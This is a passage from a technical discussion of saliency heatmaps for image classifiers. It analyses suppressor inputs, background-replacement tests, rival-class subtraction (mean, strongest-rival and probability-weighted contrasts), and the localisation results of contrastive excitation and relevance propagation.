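The gradient therefore assigns importance to the suppressor whenever the two noises are correlated. Tests that remove an input or shuffle its values and measure the increase in error do the same, because the classifier gets worse without the suppressor. So a method can pass a removal test while highlighting something that carries no information about the class.

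Wilming and colleagues treat a score on the background pixel as a failure, because they call an input important only if it is statistically associated with the class. That definition is reasonable for someone who wants to learn about horses, but less so for someone who wants to know what the classifier computes. Changing only the background pixel changes the classifier's output, so a score on that pixel is faithful to the model. But it would be wrong to conclude from the score that the classifier has learned to associate horses with certain lighting.

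It is unclear how common suppressors are in photographs. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) suggest that lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the target could be suppressors. The calculations above show that the problem can arise, but not how much of the leakage in an ordinary heatmap it explains.

### Replacing the background as a test

Editing the image can help to separate context use from an error of the heatmap method, much as cutting out the source tag did for the horse classifier. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

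1. Compute the heatmap for the target class and outline the object, by hand or with existing annotations.
2. Keep the object's pixels and replace the background in several ways: blur it, fill it with a plain colour, and swap in backgrounds from other photographs of the same class and of different classes.
3. Record the target logit for the original image $x$ and for each edited image $x'$, and compute the change $\Delta = y^c(x) - y^c(x')$.
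4. Repeat the edit on the bright patch alone, and on a dark patch of background of the same size.
5. Do this for many images and check whether the changes in the logit are larger where the heatmap puts more score.

In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) use the same difference $\Delta$ to decide whether a classifier relies on a cue. The logit works better here than the probability, which can stay close to 1 while the evidence weakens considerably. Recording the logits of rival classes as well shows whether the background supports the target class specifically or several classes.

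| Heatmap on the patch | Target logit after the edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Falls clearly | The model uses the patch |
| Bright | Hardly changes | The method made an error, or the model has the same evidence elsewhere |
| Dark | Falls clearly | The heatmap misses the evidence or shows it in the wrong place |
| Dark | Hardly changes | No sign that the model uses the patch |

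The case in the third row is a real possibility, especially for heatmaps computed at a late layer. Wang and Lu ran pairs of images, one with a cue and one without, through the same network and measured how much of the difference in activations remained at the cue's original location. This share fell in deeper layers. In still deeper layers, replacing the activations at that location no longer undid the cue's effect on the prediction. At that depth, the effect of the water may have spread to cells over the boat, where Grad-CAM would show it.

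The main weakness of the test is that the edited image may look unnatural. If an object has a hard edge or the wrong lighting, the logit can fall even though the model never used the original background. A control image with the same kind of edit reduces this problem. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports results for SigLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, on ImageNet-9, a collection of objects pasted onto new backgrounds. Accuracy was 96.4% on the original photographs, 89.4% with a background from another photograph of the same class, and 78.4% with a background from a random class. The first drop, of 7 points, may come partly from the pasting. Both edited sets contain pasted objects, so the further drop of 11 points is better evidence that the encoder uses the background to identify the class.

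The type of replacement matters too. In *ContextShift* (2026), which tests models that locate objects, plain colours did the least harm and smooth, large-scale noise did the most. An evaluator who tried only one of these could greatly underestimate or overestimate the reliance on context. Bersch and colleagues found that automatically filling in a removed region often left repeated textures, impossible structures or remains of the object, so they supervised the process by hand and discarded backgrounds that did not look right.

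Replacing a suppressor also changes the logit, so suppressors need a separate check. In the photograph of the horse in strong light, the pixel values are 7 and 3 and the logit is 1. A new background with a value of 1 would raise the logit to 5, while one with a value of 4 would lower it to −1. If the replacements have the same mix of lighting as the originals, the changes average to zero over many images. Removing rails from photographs of trains would instead lower the "train" logit on average. Another check is to hide the object and see whether the background alone predicts the class, which rails would do but the light would not.

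### Why the same highlight is right for some users and wrong for others

If someone uses a heatmap to outline the train in a photograph, a highlight on the tracks will make the outline wrong, even when the classifier really did use the tracks. They have good reason to count that highlight as an error. The same is true of a highlight on the faucet in a heatmap for "sink". For outlining objects, a method that removes the surroundings is better even if it hides part of the classifier's evidence.

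An auditor needs to see whether a train classifier depends on the tracks, because such a classifier may miss a derailed train or report a train on an empty line. A heatmap confined to the train would not show this dependence. The auditor should therefore be wary of any method that developers have tuned for location scores, and of a difference heatmap whose rival class responds to the same tracks, since the subtraction could remove the tracks from the heatmap.

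Stalder and colleagues presented the highlighted tracks as an example of how their method can expose an unintended bias, but they also scored the masks against object outlines, which makes highlighting the tracks a mistake. They acknowledged that a classifier need not use the whole object and defended the outlines as a standard basis for comparison.

Even among auditors, the right explanation depends on the question. *Explainable AI needs formalization* contrasts a developer who wants to find every input a model uses with a physician who wants to know whether the model relies on inputs with no biological relevance. The developer needs to see a suppressor, an input the model uses only to cancel noise, because deleting it would make the model worse. A physician who sees the same input highlighted could reject a sound model unless someone explains why the model uses it.

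## What subtraction cancels and what it leaves

Subtracting a rival class's heatmap cancels any background score the two classes share, whatever its cause. The main argument for subtracting is that part of the logit does not affect the classifier's answer.

### Why one logit is ambiguous

Adding ten to every logit changes no probability, and the same is true if the added amount varies from image to image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, take any function $g$ of the image $x$ and add it to every logit:

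$$\tilde y^c(x) = y^c(x) + g(x) \quad \text{for every class } c.$$

The factor $\exp(g(x))$ then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of softmax and cancels. The old and new networks give the same probabilities for every image, but their gradients differ:

$$\nabla \tilde y^c = \nabla y^c + \nabla g.$$

If every logit includes the same term $g$, equal to ten times the brightness of the sky, the heatmaps for "horse", "cow" and "car" all highlight the sky. Subtracting one logit from another cancels $g$. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

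Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, carried this out on VGG19, a deeper relative of VGG16. They summed the activations in the top left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by ten, and added the result to every logit. The Grad-CAM heatmap for "soccer ball" moved from the ball to the upper left corner, and so did the heatmap for "maze" on the same photograph. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change. Further training would not correct the altered network, because the loss depends only on the probabilities and its derivative with respect to the added term is zero.

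The highlight in this demonstration is confined to the corner, which is puzzling. Standard Grad-CAM would average the added derivative over the whole grid, raising all channel weights equally and brightening every active cell. The result suggests that the demonstration used a version that weights cells separately.

The highlighted corner is still faithful to the altered logit, which really does depend on it. Nor does the argument show that ordinary networks contain a large $g$. Rearranging softmax gives the part that all classes share:

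$$y^c = \log p^c + \log \sum_d \exp(y^d).$$

The last term is the same for every class, so each logit's gradient is the gradient of that class's log-probability plus a map shared by all classes. Srinivas and Fleuret interpret the logits as log-densities, which measure how likely an image and a class are to occur together. The shared term would then measure how typical the image is, whatever its class, and grass could get a high score in the heatmap simply because it makes the image look like a normal photograph.

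They tested this reading by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, so that its implied densities fitted real images better. Its gradients were better at finding pixels that could be deleted without harm, even when the pixels were deleted from a separate, standard network's inputs. This supports the idea that logit gradients contain information about images in general. The training also lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%.

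### Three ways to choose the rival

With more than two classes, there are several ways to choose what to subtract. Let $E^c$ be the heatmap for class $c$ before any ReLU, and let $C$ be the number of classes. Wang and Wang compare three contrasts.

The mean contrast subtracts the average of all the rivals:

$$D^c_{\text{mean}} = E^c - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{s \neq c} E^s.$$

The strongest-rival contrast subtracts only the rival with the highest logit:

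$$D^c_{\text{max}} = E^c - E^r, \qquad r = \arg\max_{s \neq c} y^s.$$

The weighted contrast, which Wang and Wang propose, subtracts every rival in proportion to its probability:

$$D^c_{\text{wtd}} = E^c - \sum_{s \neq c} \alpha_s E^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{\exp(y^s)}{\sum_{k \neq c}\exp(y^k)} = \frac{p^s}{1-p^c}.$$

In all three contrasts, the rivals' weights sum to one, so a score that every class shares cancels exactly. If the logits are 5 for "horse", 3 for "cow" and 0 for "car", the mean contrast for "horse" gives cow and car a weight of 0.5 each. The strongest-rival contrast gives cow all the weight, and the weighted contrast gives cow 0.95 and car 0.05. Under the strongest-rival contrast, the two highest-scoring classes are each other's rivals, so their heatmaps are exact negatives and contain nothing about the third class.

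The weighted contrast turns out to be a heatmap of the softmax probability. The derivatives of softmax are

$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial y^c} = p^c(1-p^c), \qquad \frac{\partial p^c}{\partial y^s} = -p^c p^s \quad (s \neq c).$$

By the chain rule, the derivative of the probability with respect to any activation $A$ is

$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial A} = p^c(1-p^c)\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A} - \sum_{s\neq c} p^c p^s \frac{\partial y^s}{\partial A} = p^c(1-p^c)\left[\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A} - \sum_{s \neq c}\alpha_s\frac{\partial y^s}{\partial A}\right].$$

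The bracketed term is the weighted contrast of the logit derivatives. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM only average these derivatives or multiply them by activations, and both steps preserve sums and differences. The heatmap of the probability is therefore $p^c(1-p^c)$ times the weighted contrast of the logit heatmaps. This factor is the same at every location, so rescaling the heatmap removes it. One backward pass from the probability gives the same picture as computing and combining $C$ separate heatmaps.

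*DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) uses a closely related target, which subtracts the logarithm of the rivals' average exponentiated logit from the target logit. Differentiating that logarithm gives exactly the weights $\alpha_s$. Apart from a constant, this target is $\log\big(p^c/(1-p^c)\big)$, the log-odds of the target class, so the weighted contrast shows which locations raise the odds of "horse" against all other classes. With only two classes, all three contrasts are the same, and the probability depends only on $y^1 - y^2$.

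Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, gives the same result in another form,

$$E^c_{\text{prob}} = p^c \sum_{k \neq c} p^k \left(E^c - E^k\right),$$

and points out a practical problem. If the classifier is almost certain, the rivals' probabilities are close to zero and so is the whole heatmap. A ResNet-18 gave "axolotl" a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$ for one photograph, and Grad-CAM on the probability failed to highlight the animal. In exact arithmetic, rescaling would restore the picture, but a computer with ordinary precision rounds $1 - p^c$ to zero. Computing the weighted contrast directly from the logits avoids the problem.

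Cai instead explains the sum of the logit and the log-probability, which gives

$$E^c + \sum_{k\neq c} p^k\left(E^c - E^k\right).$$

This restores the axolotl, but also the shared background. At a cell where every class has the same score, the second term is zero and the first remains in full. Evidence that belongs only to the target grows by a factor of $2 - p^c$, which is only 1.1 when $p^c$ is 0.9, so for a confident classifier the result is almost the same as the single-class heatmap.

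The same algebra explains why, in one example from *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023), Grad-CAM heatmaps from the probability and from its logarithm were barely distinguishable. The gradients of the probability and its logarithm differ only by the factor $p^c$, which rescaling removes. The heatmaps did differ for a method that sums gradients over a series of altered images, because $p^c$ changes from image to image.

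Wang and Wang also tested the contrasts on input gradients. They changed each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs very slightly, following the signs of the gradient, and ran nine networks on the results. Following the weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the accuracy more than following the logit or the other two contrasts. This mostly confirms the algebra, since the weighted contrast is proportional to the gradient of the probability, but it also shows that raising the logit is a poor way to raise the probability.

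A heatmap that agrees better with the probability doesn't always locate the relevant area better. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests heatmaps on networks with a planted trigger, a pattern that controls the answer and has a known position. Class activation methods tended to do better when they explained probabilities, but gradient methods and methods that add up gradients along a path located the relevant area better when they explained logits.

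### A duck on the water

A small example shows what the choice of rival does to the background. Suppose a photograph has four cells, which contain a duck's head, its body, some water and some sky. The network has three feature maps:

- The beak map has an activation of 3 at the head.
- The feather map has 1 at the head and 3 at the body.
- The water map has 2 at the water.

All other activations are zero. The network has three classes, with these weights:

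| Class | Beak | Feathers | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gull | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Songbird | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Each class's heatmap is its class activation map, and the class's logit is the sum of that map over the four cells. The head scores $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 7$ for "duck". The logits are 12 for "duck", 7.5 for "gull" and 5 for "songbird", so the network assigns "duck" a probability of about 99%.

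| Heatmap | Head | Body | Water | Sky | Share of positive score on the duck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 83% |
| Gull | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Songbird | 4 | 3 | −2 | 0 | – |
| Duck minus gull | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Duck minus songbird | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 43% |
| Duck, mean contrast | 3.75 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 65% |
| Duck, weighted contrast | 4.39 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 94% |

The water raises the "duck" and "gull" scores equally, so it cancels when the "gull" heatmap is subtracted. Songbirds are less likely to be on water, so the network gives water a negative weight for "songbird". Subtracting that negative score doubles the water's value from 2 to 4 and makes it the brightest cell. The pointing game would count the single-class heatmap as a hit and the difference heatmap as a miss, even though the difference heatmap correctly shows that the water is the strongest reason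 to prefer "duck" to "songbird".

The duck's body disappears from every difference heatmap because all three birds have feathers. Similar classes tend to share surroundings, so subtracting one class's heatmap from another's works well for removing background, but they also share most of the object, so most of that is removed too. The difference heatmap keeps only the part that distinguishes the two classes, which is often small. The reverse subtraction, gull minus duck, is −4.5 at the head and zero elsewhere, so the heatmap for "gull rather than duck" is blank after a ReLU.

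Most real scores will cancel only in part. Suppose a background patch scores $b$ for the target and $b'$ for the rival, and the brightest part of the object scores $o$ and $o'$. If $b$, $o$ and $o - o'$ are positive, then

$$\frac{b-b'}{o-o'} < \frac{b}{o} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \frac{b'}{b} > \frac{o'}{o}.$$

Subtracting a rival class's heatmap darkens the background relative to the object only if the rival's score is a larger fraction of the original score on the background than on the object. Suppose the grass scores 3 for "horse" and 2 for "cow", while the horse's body scores 10 and 9.5. In the "horse" heatmap, the grass is 30% as bright as the body. Subtraction removes two thirds of the grass's score but 95% of the body's, leaving 1 for the grass and 0.5 for the body, so the grass is now twice as bright.

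### Scores on unused regions

With Grad-CAM, a region that neither class uses often doesn't cancel. In the two-cell example, the target logit was twice the top cell's activation, yet Grad-CAM gave the top and bottom cells scores of 1 and 3, the same as their activations.

Let the rival logit equal the top activation, so that it ignores the bottom cell too. The rival's derivatives are 1 and 0, its channel weight is 0.5, and its scores are 0.5 and 1.5. The difference is

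$$(1, 3) - (0.5, 1.5) = (0.5, 1.5).$$

After rescaling, the difference heatmap shows the same pattern as before subtraction, with the unused cell still three times as bright as the used one. With a single feature map, each heatmap is a multiple of that map, and so is their difference. Subtraction can therefore only keep the pattern, invert it or erase it.

Erasing it may also be a mistake. Suppose the rival logit were twice the *bottom* activation. Its channel weight would also be 1, so the difference heatmap would be blank, even though the target logit (2) would depend only on the top cell and the rival logit (6) only on the bottom one.

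With many feature maps, the difference at an unused cell is

$$\sum_k \left(\alpha^c_k - \alpha^r_k\right) A^k_{ij},$$

where $\alpha^c_k$ and $\alpha^r_k$ are the two classes' channel weights. This is zero if the weights agree for every map that is active there, or if the disagreements happen to balance. The weights come from regions that the network does use, so nothing ensures either. HiResCAM gives the right answer in the first case, with $(2,0) - (1,0) = (1,0)$, but its single-class heatmap was already free of the error. Subtraction is no substitute for a correct heatmap method. Nor can it move a score back to the right place if evidence from the grass appears over the horse because of a wide receptive field.

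### Why the mean rival changes almost nothing

Wang and Wang found that, on a collection of 200 bird species, contrasting a class with the average of all its rivals gave almost the same heatmap as plain Grad-CAM, although averaging seems a fair way to remove what classes have in common. Measurements by Piland and colleagues on ImageNet agree. Wang and Wang suggest that positive and negative rival scores cancel and that dividing by 199 shrinks what is left. The division alone can't be the reason, because the sum it divides has 199 terms. The way such networks learn can explain why the scores cancel.

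The derivation below depends on four assumptions. The last layer is linear. Training minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. It uses ordinary gradient descent, with or without momentum. It also uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and runs long enough for the decay to take effect.

**The gradients sum to zero.** Let $h_k$ be the value of feature $k$ that enters the last layer, so that $y^c = \sum_k w^c_k h_k + b^c$. For a training image whose correct class is $t$, the derivative of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is

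$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w^c_k} = \left(p^c - \mathbb{1}[c = t]\right) h_k.$$

If the probabilities are 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006 and the first class is correct, the brackets are −0.124, 0.118 and 0.006. The brackets always sum to zero because the probabilities sum to one and exactly one class is correct. A training step therefore leaves the sum of the classes' weights for feature $k$ unchanged.

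**Weight decay shrinks the sum.** The gradients leave the sum $S_k = \sum_c w^c_k$ unchanged, so only weight decay acts on it. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive

$$S_k(\tau) = e^{-\lambda \tau} S_k(0),$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay and $\tau$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. They trained a VGG-16 on a small version of ImageNet for 100 epochs, and the summed weights of its last layer closely followed the predicted curves.

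**The rivals become a faint negative of the target.** Once the sum is close to zero, the rivals' weights add up to $-w^c_k$, and their mean is $-w^c_k/(C-1)$. Subtracting it gives

$$w^c_k - \left(-\frac{w^c_k}{C-1}\right) = \frac{C}{C-1}\, w^c_k.$$

The gradient of a logit is a weighted sum of the gradients of the features, with these same weights. A Grad-CAM, HiResCAM or signed gradient heatmap therefore changes by the same factor:

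$$D^c_{\text{mean}} \approx \frac{C}{C-1}\,E^c.$$

For 1,000 classes the factor is 1.001. Rescaling would remove even a large factor, so the picture stays the same.

A related identity needs none of these assumptions about training. If $\bar E$ is the average heatmap over all classes, including the target, then

$$D^c_{\text{mean}} = \frac{C}{C-1}\left(E^c - \bar E\right).$$

The mean contrast removes the average heatmap and nothing else, and the training argument says that this average is close to zero.

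The mean contrast changed the duck heatmap because the weights in that example sum to 3.5, 3 and 1, which doesn't meet the condition. Subtracting each feature's average weight from its weight in all three classes lowers the three logits equally, so the probabilities don't change. The duck's weights become 0.83, 0 and 0.67, and its single-class heatmap becomes 2.5, 0, 1.33 and 0, which is the earlier mean contrast divided by 1.5.

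Many networks give identical probabilities, and weight decay thus tends to lead to one whose last layer has no response common to all classes. This weakens the argument from shift invariance for ordinary networks, though not for deliberately altered ones. Subtracting the mean heatmap can still leave background that only some classes share. For example, water may raise the scores for "duck" and "gull" while lowering those for hundreds of other classes, so that its average effect over all classes is zero. Subtracting the gull heatmap from the duck heatmap would then cancel the water, while subtracting the mean would leave it in place.

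*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) independently supports the zero sum. It studies a simplified model in which training can set the last layer's inputs freely. With cross-entropy and weight decay, the class weight vectors in every optimal solution have equal length, are spread out at equal angles, and sum to zero. In real networks, training can't set those inputs so freely, so the sum may only be close to zero.

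With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0001 and no momentum, 37% of the initial sum would remain after 100,000 steps. But the assumption about long training matters less than this suggests, because networks usually start with random weights centred on zero, which largely average out over many classes.

The choice of training algorithm is a more serious limitation. Adam, a popular alternative to ordinary gradient descent, divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of its past gradients. The gradients still sum to zero over the classes, but the updates generally don't. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows this for language models, in which the classes are the possible next word fragments. In nine small-scale settings, the average of the class vectors was 63% to 82% as long as a typical class vector. With a version of Adam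 that uses the same divisor for every class, the figure was at most 3%. The paper attributes the effect to the very uneven frequencies of words, so it may be weaker for image collections with equally common classes. For a classifier trained with Adam, it is worth computing $\bar E$ before assuming that the mean contrast will do nothing.

### Subtracting a negated copy

The rival can also be the target's opposite. Zhang and colleagues build a "non-elephant" unit by reversing the sign of every weight that leads into the "elephant" output. Subtracting this unit's heatmap may have no effect, depending on how the saliency method treats signs.

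A class activation map is a weighted sum, so reversing the weights reverses the map:

$$E^c - (-E^c) = 2E^c.$$

Every score doubles, and the highest point stays where it was. In the pointing game on the difficult VOC07 images, Zhang and colleagues measured 61.9% for class activation maps both before and after the subtraction. A heatmap of gradient magnitudes discards the sign, so the two heatmaps are identical and their difference is zero everywhere:

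$$|g| - |-g| = 0.$$

A negated copy can help only if the method treats positive and negative weights differently and still produces two different heatmaps. Zhang and colleagues' method, excitation backpropagation, passes scores down only through positive weights. The target's heatmap therefore follows the target's positive weights, while the copy's heatmap follows the weights that were negative before they were negated.

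In many two-class networks, the last layer's weights sum to zero over the two classes, so the rival's weights are exactly the negative of the target's. Subtracting the rival's signed heatmap from the target's then only doubles the target's heatmap. All the background remains, including suppressors such as the background pixel in the lighting example.

The zero map also shows why the order of operations matters. Taking absolute values, applying a ReLU or rescaling before the subtraction can give a different result from doing so afterwards. In the duck example, applying a ReLU first changes the songbird's water score from −2 to 0. Duck minus songbird is then 3, 0, 2 and 0, and the peak returns to the head. The map looks better only because the ReLU has discarded the evidence that water counts against a songbird. If each heatmap is also divided by its own maximum before the subtraction, the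 head scores 1 in both and cancels, the body becomes negative, and only the water stays bright.

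## Contrastive backpropagation and its localisation results

Zhang and colleagues introduced excitation backpropagation in 2016, together with a contrastive form that subtracts the heatmap for a copy of the output unit with negated weights. They tested both on networks that are now old.

### Passing a probability down the network

The method places a probability of 1 on the target class's output unit and passes it down layer by layer. Each unit divides its probability among the units below it, according to how strongly each one excites it. If unit $j$ has activation $a_j$ and feeds unit $i$ through the weight $w_{ji}$, its share is

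$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{a_j\, w^+_{ji}}{\sum_k a_k\, w^+_{ki}}, \qquad P(j) = \sum_i P(j \mid i)\,P(i),$$

where $w^+$ equals the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a contest in which a random draw selects one winner per layer, and $P(j)$ is the probability that unit $j$ wins. An older model of human attention always selects the strongest unit, which gives a heatmap with only two values, on and off. Drawing at random gives graded scores.

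The formula requires non-negative activations, which ReLU guarantees. The downward pass usually stops at an intermediate layer, where summing the probabilities over all feature maps gives one score per location.

Sixt and colleagues point out that this is the same rule as positive-only relevance propagation, so it also tends to give similar heatmaps for every class. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the "elephant" heatmap highlighted the zebra too.

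### Subtracting the "non-elephant" heatmap

To separate the classes, Zhang and colleagues subtract the heatmap of the sign-reversed "non-elephant" unit. Suppose the last hidden layer has two active units, one with a positive weight for "elephant" and one with a negative weight. "Elephant" passes all its probability to the first unit, and "non-elephant" passes all of its probability to the second. These units might then divide it among four parts of the image as follows:

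| Heatmap | Trunk | Elephant's body | Zebra | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Non-elephant | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Difference | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |

The grass and the elephant's body cancel because both hidden units respond equally to them. The last step sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the trunk.

The signs change only in the top layer, where every hidden unit belongs to one side or the other, so nothing can cancel until the signals reach features that feed both sides. Because the probabilities depend linearly on the starting signal, the method can subtract just below the output and propagate the difference down in a single pass. Each side's probabilities sum to one, so the difference always has a positive part unless the two sides are identical.

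### Results in the pointing game

Zhang and colleagues retrained the output layers of three ImageNet networks for VOC07 and COCO. The table shows each network's pointing-game accuracy, in per cent, before and after the subtraction. CNN-S is an improved version of AlexNet.

| Network | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-S | 73.7 → 78.7 | 52.9 → 61.7 | 35.0 → 43.0 | 27.7 → 37.0 |
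| VGG16 | 76.9 → 80.0 | 55.1 → 66.8 | 39.5 → 49.6 | 32.5 → 44.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 79.3 → 85.1 | 60.4 → 72.3 | 43.6 → 53.8 | 37.1 → 48.3 |

Accuracy rose in every case. On VOC07, it rose more for the difficult images, which always contain a second class that the heatmap could mark by mistake. The contrastive form was the best method for 69 of COCO's 80 classes, especially for small objects such as ties and remote controls. With CNN-S on all VOC07 images, however, it beat input gradients by only 0.1 percentage points (78.7% to 78.6%).

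The same subtraction left class activation maps unchanged but helped deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation that also discards negative signals during the backward pass. With GoogLeNet on the difficult VOC07 images, it raised deconvolution's accuracy from 49.4% to 67.7%. For this test, Zhang and colleagues scaled deconvolution's two heatmaps to the same total before subtracting.

Scale mattered even more for excitation backpropagation. Without the division that makes each unit's shares sum to one, the contrastive form scored 41.6%, slightly worse than always pointing at the centre of the image. In the elephant example, if the "non-elephant" scores were five times as large, every difference would be negative and the heatmap would be blank. Scaling the two finished heatmaps to the same total before subtracting raised accuracy to 58.1%. Both results were below the 60.4% that plain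 excitation backpropagation scored without any subtraction.

### Smaller heatmaps and worse boxes

The subtraction made localisation much worse in another experiment in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues drew a box around the bright region of each heatmap for about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and counted an error if the box's intersection over union with the annotated box was below 0.5. Plain excitation backpropagation had an error rate of 38.7%, the lowest in the comparison, while the contrastive form had 57.0%.

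The paper's explanation is that the contrastive heatmap usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object, such as the trunk in the example. The best threshold for the contrastive form supports this. It was zero, so the box enclosed every pixel with a positive score. If the boxes had mostly been too large, a higher threshold would have worked better.

Results on Flickr30k Entities, a collection of photographs whose captions have phrases linked to boxes, show the same trade-off. The task was to rank candidate boxes for each phrase. For small objects, the subtraction raised the share of phrases with a correct box in first place from 15.0% to 21.2%, but over all objects it lowered this share from 28.5% to 26.2%. The share with a correct box among the top five rose from 37.7% to 47.6% for clothing but fell from 68.6% to 63.5% for people. The contrastive heatmap is therefore probably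 better for finding a small item such as a tie, but worse for outlining the person wearing it.

### When the surroundings are the distinctive part

Zhang and colleagues also show two typical failures, in which the heatmap for "sink" falls on the faucet and the heatmap for "skis" falls on the ski poles. They say the network's attention "falsely focuses" on the faucet and the poles because these so often appear with the target.

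This looks more like the model using context than an error in the heatmap method. Li and colleagues found a similar case in a ResNet-50 trained on COCO, which seemed to recognise skis by their poles, although neither group removed the poles to check. If a faucet raises the "sink" logit, there is no reason to expect reversing the weights to cancel its contribution, because hidden units that respond to faucets and have positive weights for "sink" contribute only to the "sink" side of the subtraction.

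With videos, the subtraction made the highlight less likely to fall on the annotated target. In *Excitation Backprop for RNNs*, Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2017) extended the method to networks that process a series of frames. They tested it on 3,207 videos of 24 actions, with boxes around the people performing them. The subtraction reduced pointing accuracy from 55.8% to 37.0% when the network treated each frame separately, and from 61.5% to 39.1% when it combined information over time.

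In a surfing video, the plain heatmap highlighted the surfer, while the contrastive one highlighted the waves. In a basketball dunk video, the contrastive heatmap highlighted the hoop. Bargal and colleagues explain that a standing person looks much the same in many actions, so the surroundings better distinguish one action from another. They did not test this by editing the videos, but the effect is the same as in the duck example, where subtracting "songbird" made the water the brightest cell.

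### Contrastive relevance propagation

Gu and colleagues applied the idea to positive-only relevance propagation. They pass the target logit down to the pixels to get a heatmap $R$, pass the same amount down from an opposite class to get $R_{\text{dual}}$, and keep the positive part of the difference:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}}).$$

CLRP constructs the opposite class in two ways. CLRP1 divides the target logit equally among all the other classes and passes each share down through that class's weights. CLRP2 reverses the signs of the target's weights, as Zhang and colleagues did. Relevance propagation preserves total relevance, so the target and opposite-class heatmaps have the same sum and need no further scaling.

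CLRP1 resembles the mean contrast, but it subtracts a substantial heatmap for the average rival because the positive-only rule discards negative weights before they can cancel the positive ones. In Grad-CAM, the rivals' weights largely cancel one another, so the mean contrast hardly changes the heatmap.

Gu and colleagues tested both versions on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They made the pointing game harder by keeping the brightest pixels that together hold a chosen share of the heatmap's total score, which they call its energy. An image counts as a hit only if all the kept pixels lie inside the object's box. Both versions did much better than plain relevance propagation at every share tested. But on VGG16, guided backpropagation outperformed both when the share was small.

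They also replaced a 9-by-9-pixel patch around each heatmap's highest point with average pixel values and measured how far the target class's output fell, where a larger drop is better.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random point | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Input gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
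| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |

The subtraction increased the drop by at least a quarter on AlexNet, but only by about 4% to 5% on VGG16. Guided backpropagation performed clearly best on VGG16, even though its heatmaps hardly depend on the class. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so a method can do well on this test by highlighting whatever is conspicuous.

### What the subtraction removed

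Gu and colleagues infer from the pointing results that the cancelled pixels lie on "cluttered background or non-target objects", but their test does not distinguish between the two. Suppose 50% of a heatmap's score is on a zebra, 30% on an elephant and 20% on grass. Removing the elephant's score would raise the zebra's share of the remaining score to 71%, and removing the grass's score would raise it to 62.5%. Either change could improve the pointing result, but only the second would reduce the score on the background.

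The result could improve even if many of the cancelled pixels were on the target, because a hit requires the whole remaining area to lie inside the box, and a smaller area fits more easily. The box experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that contrastive heatmaps lose much of the object. A better test would outline the target, the other objects and the scenery separately, then report the score on each before and after the subtraction.

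It is also unclear what a cancelled score means. Sixt and colleagues compared the positive-only heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16, using a photograph of a cat and a dog. After they rescaled both heatmaps to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of the difference was only 0.000371. They say that contrastive relevance propagation gives similar results and does not solve the underlying problem.

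Small differences between heatmaps can still be informative. Gu and colleagues chose eight hidden units that were active for a photograph of a toyshop. Plain relevance propagation produced almost identical heatmaps for them, while CLRP2 highlighted a toy lion for one, a gorilla for another and a monkey for a third. Covering the patch highlighted for one unit often reduced that unit's activation more than the others'. The subtraction therefore recovered real information about the units, although this experiment did not test the background.

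### Subtracting likely rivals more strongly

Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object that CLRP1 penalises all non-target classes equally. If an elephant stands beside the target zebra in an image given to a 1,000-class network, the elephant class accounts for only 1/999 of the penalty, the same as a class absent from the picture.

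SGLRP starts from the derivatives of the softmax probability, so it penalises each competing class in proportion to that class's probability, as the weighted contrast does. The heatmap is still not the gradient of the probability, because the layers below the output use the positive-only rule instead.

Iwana and colleagues repeated the patch test on VGG16 with patches one to nine pixels wide. For the correct class, SGLRP reduced the probability more than plain relevance propagation or CLRP did at every size. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, did slightly better than SGLRP for patches at least five pixels wide.

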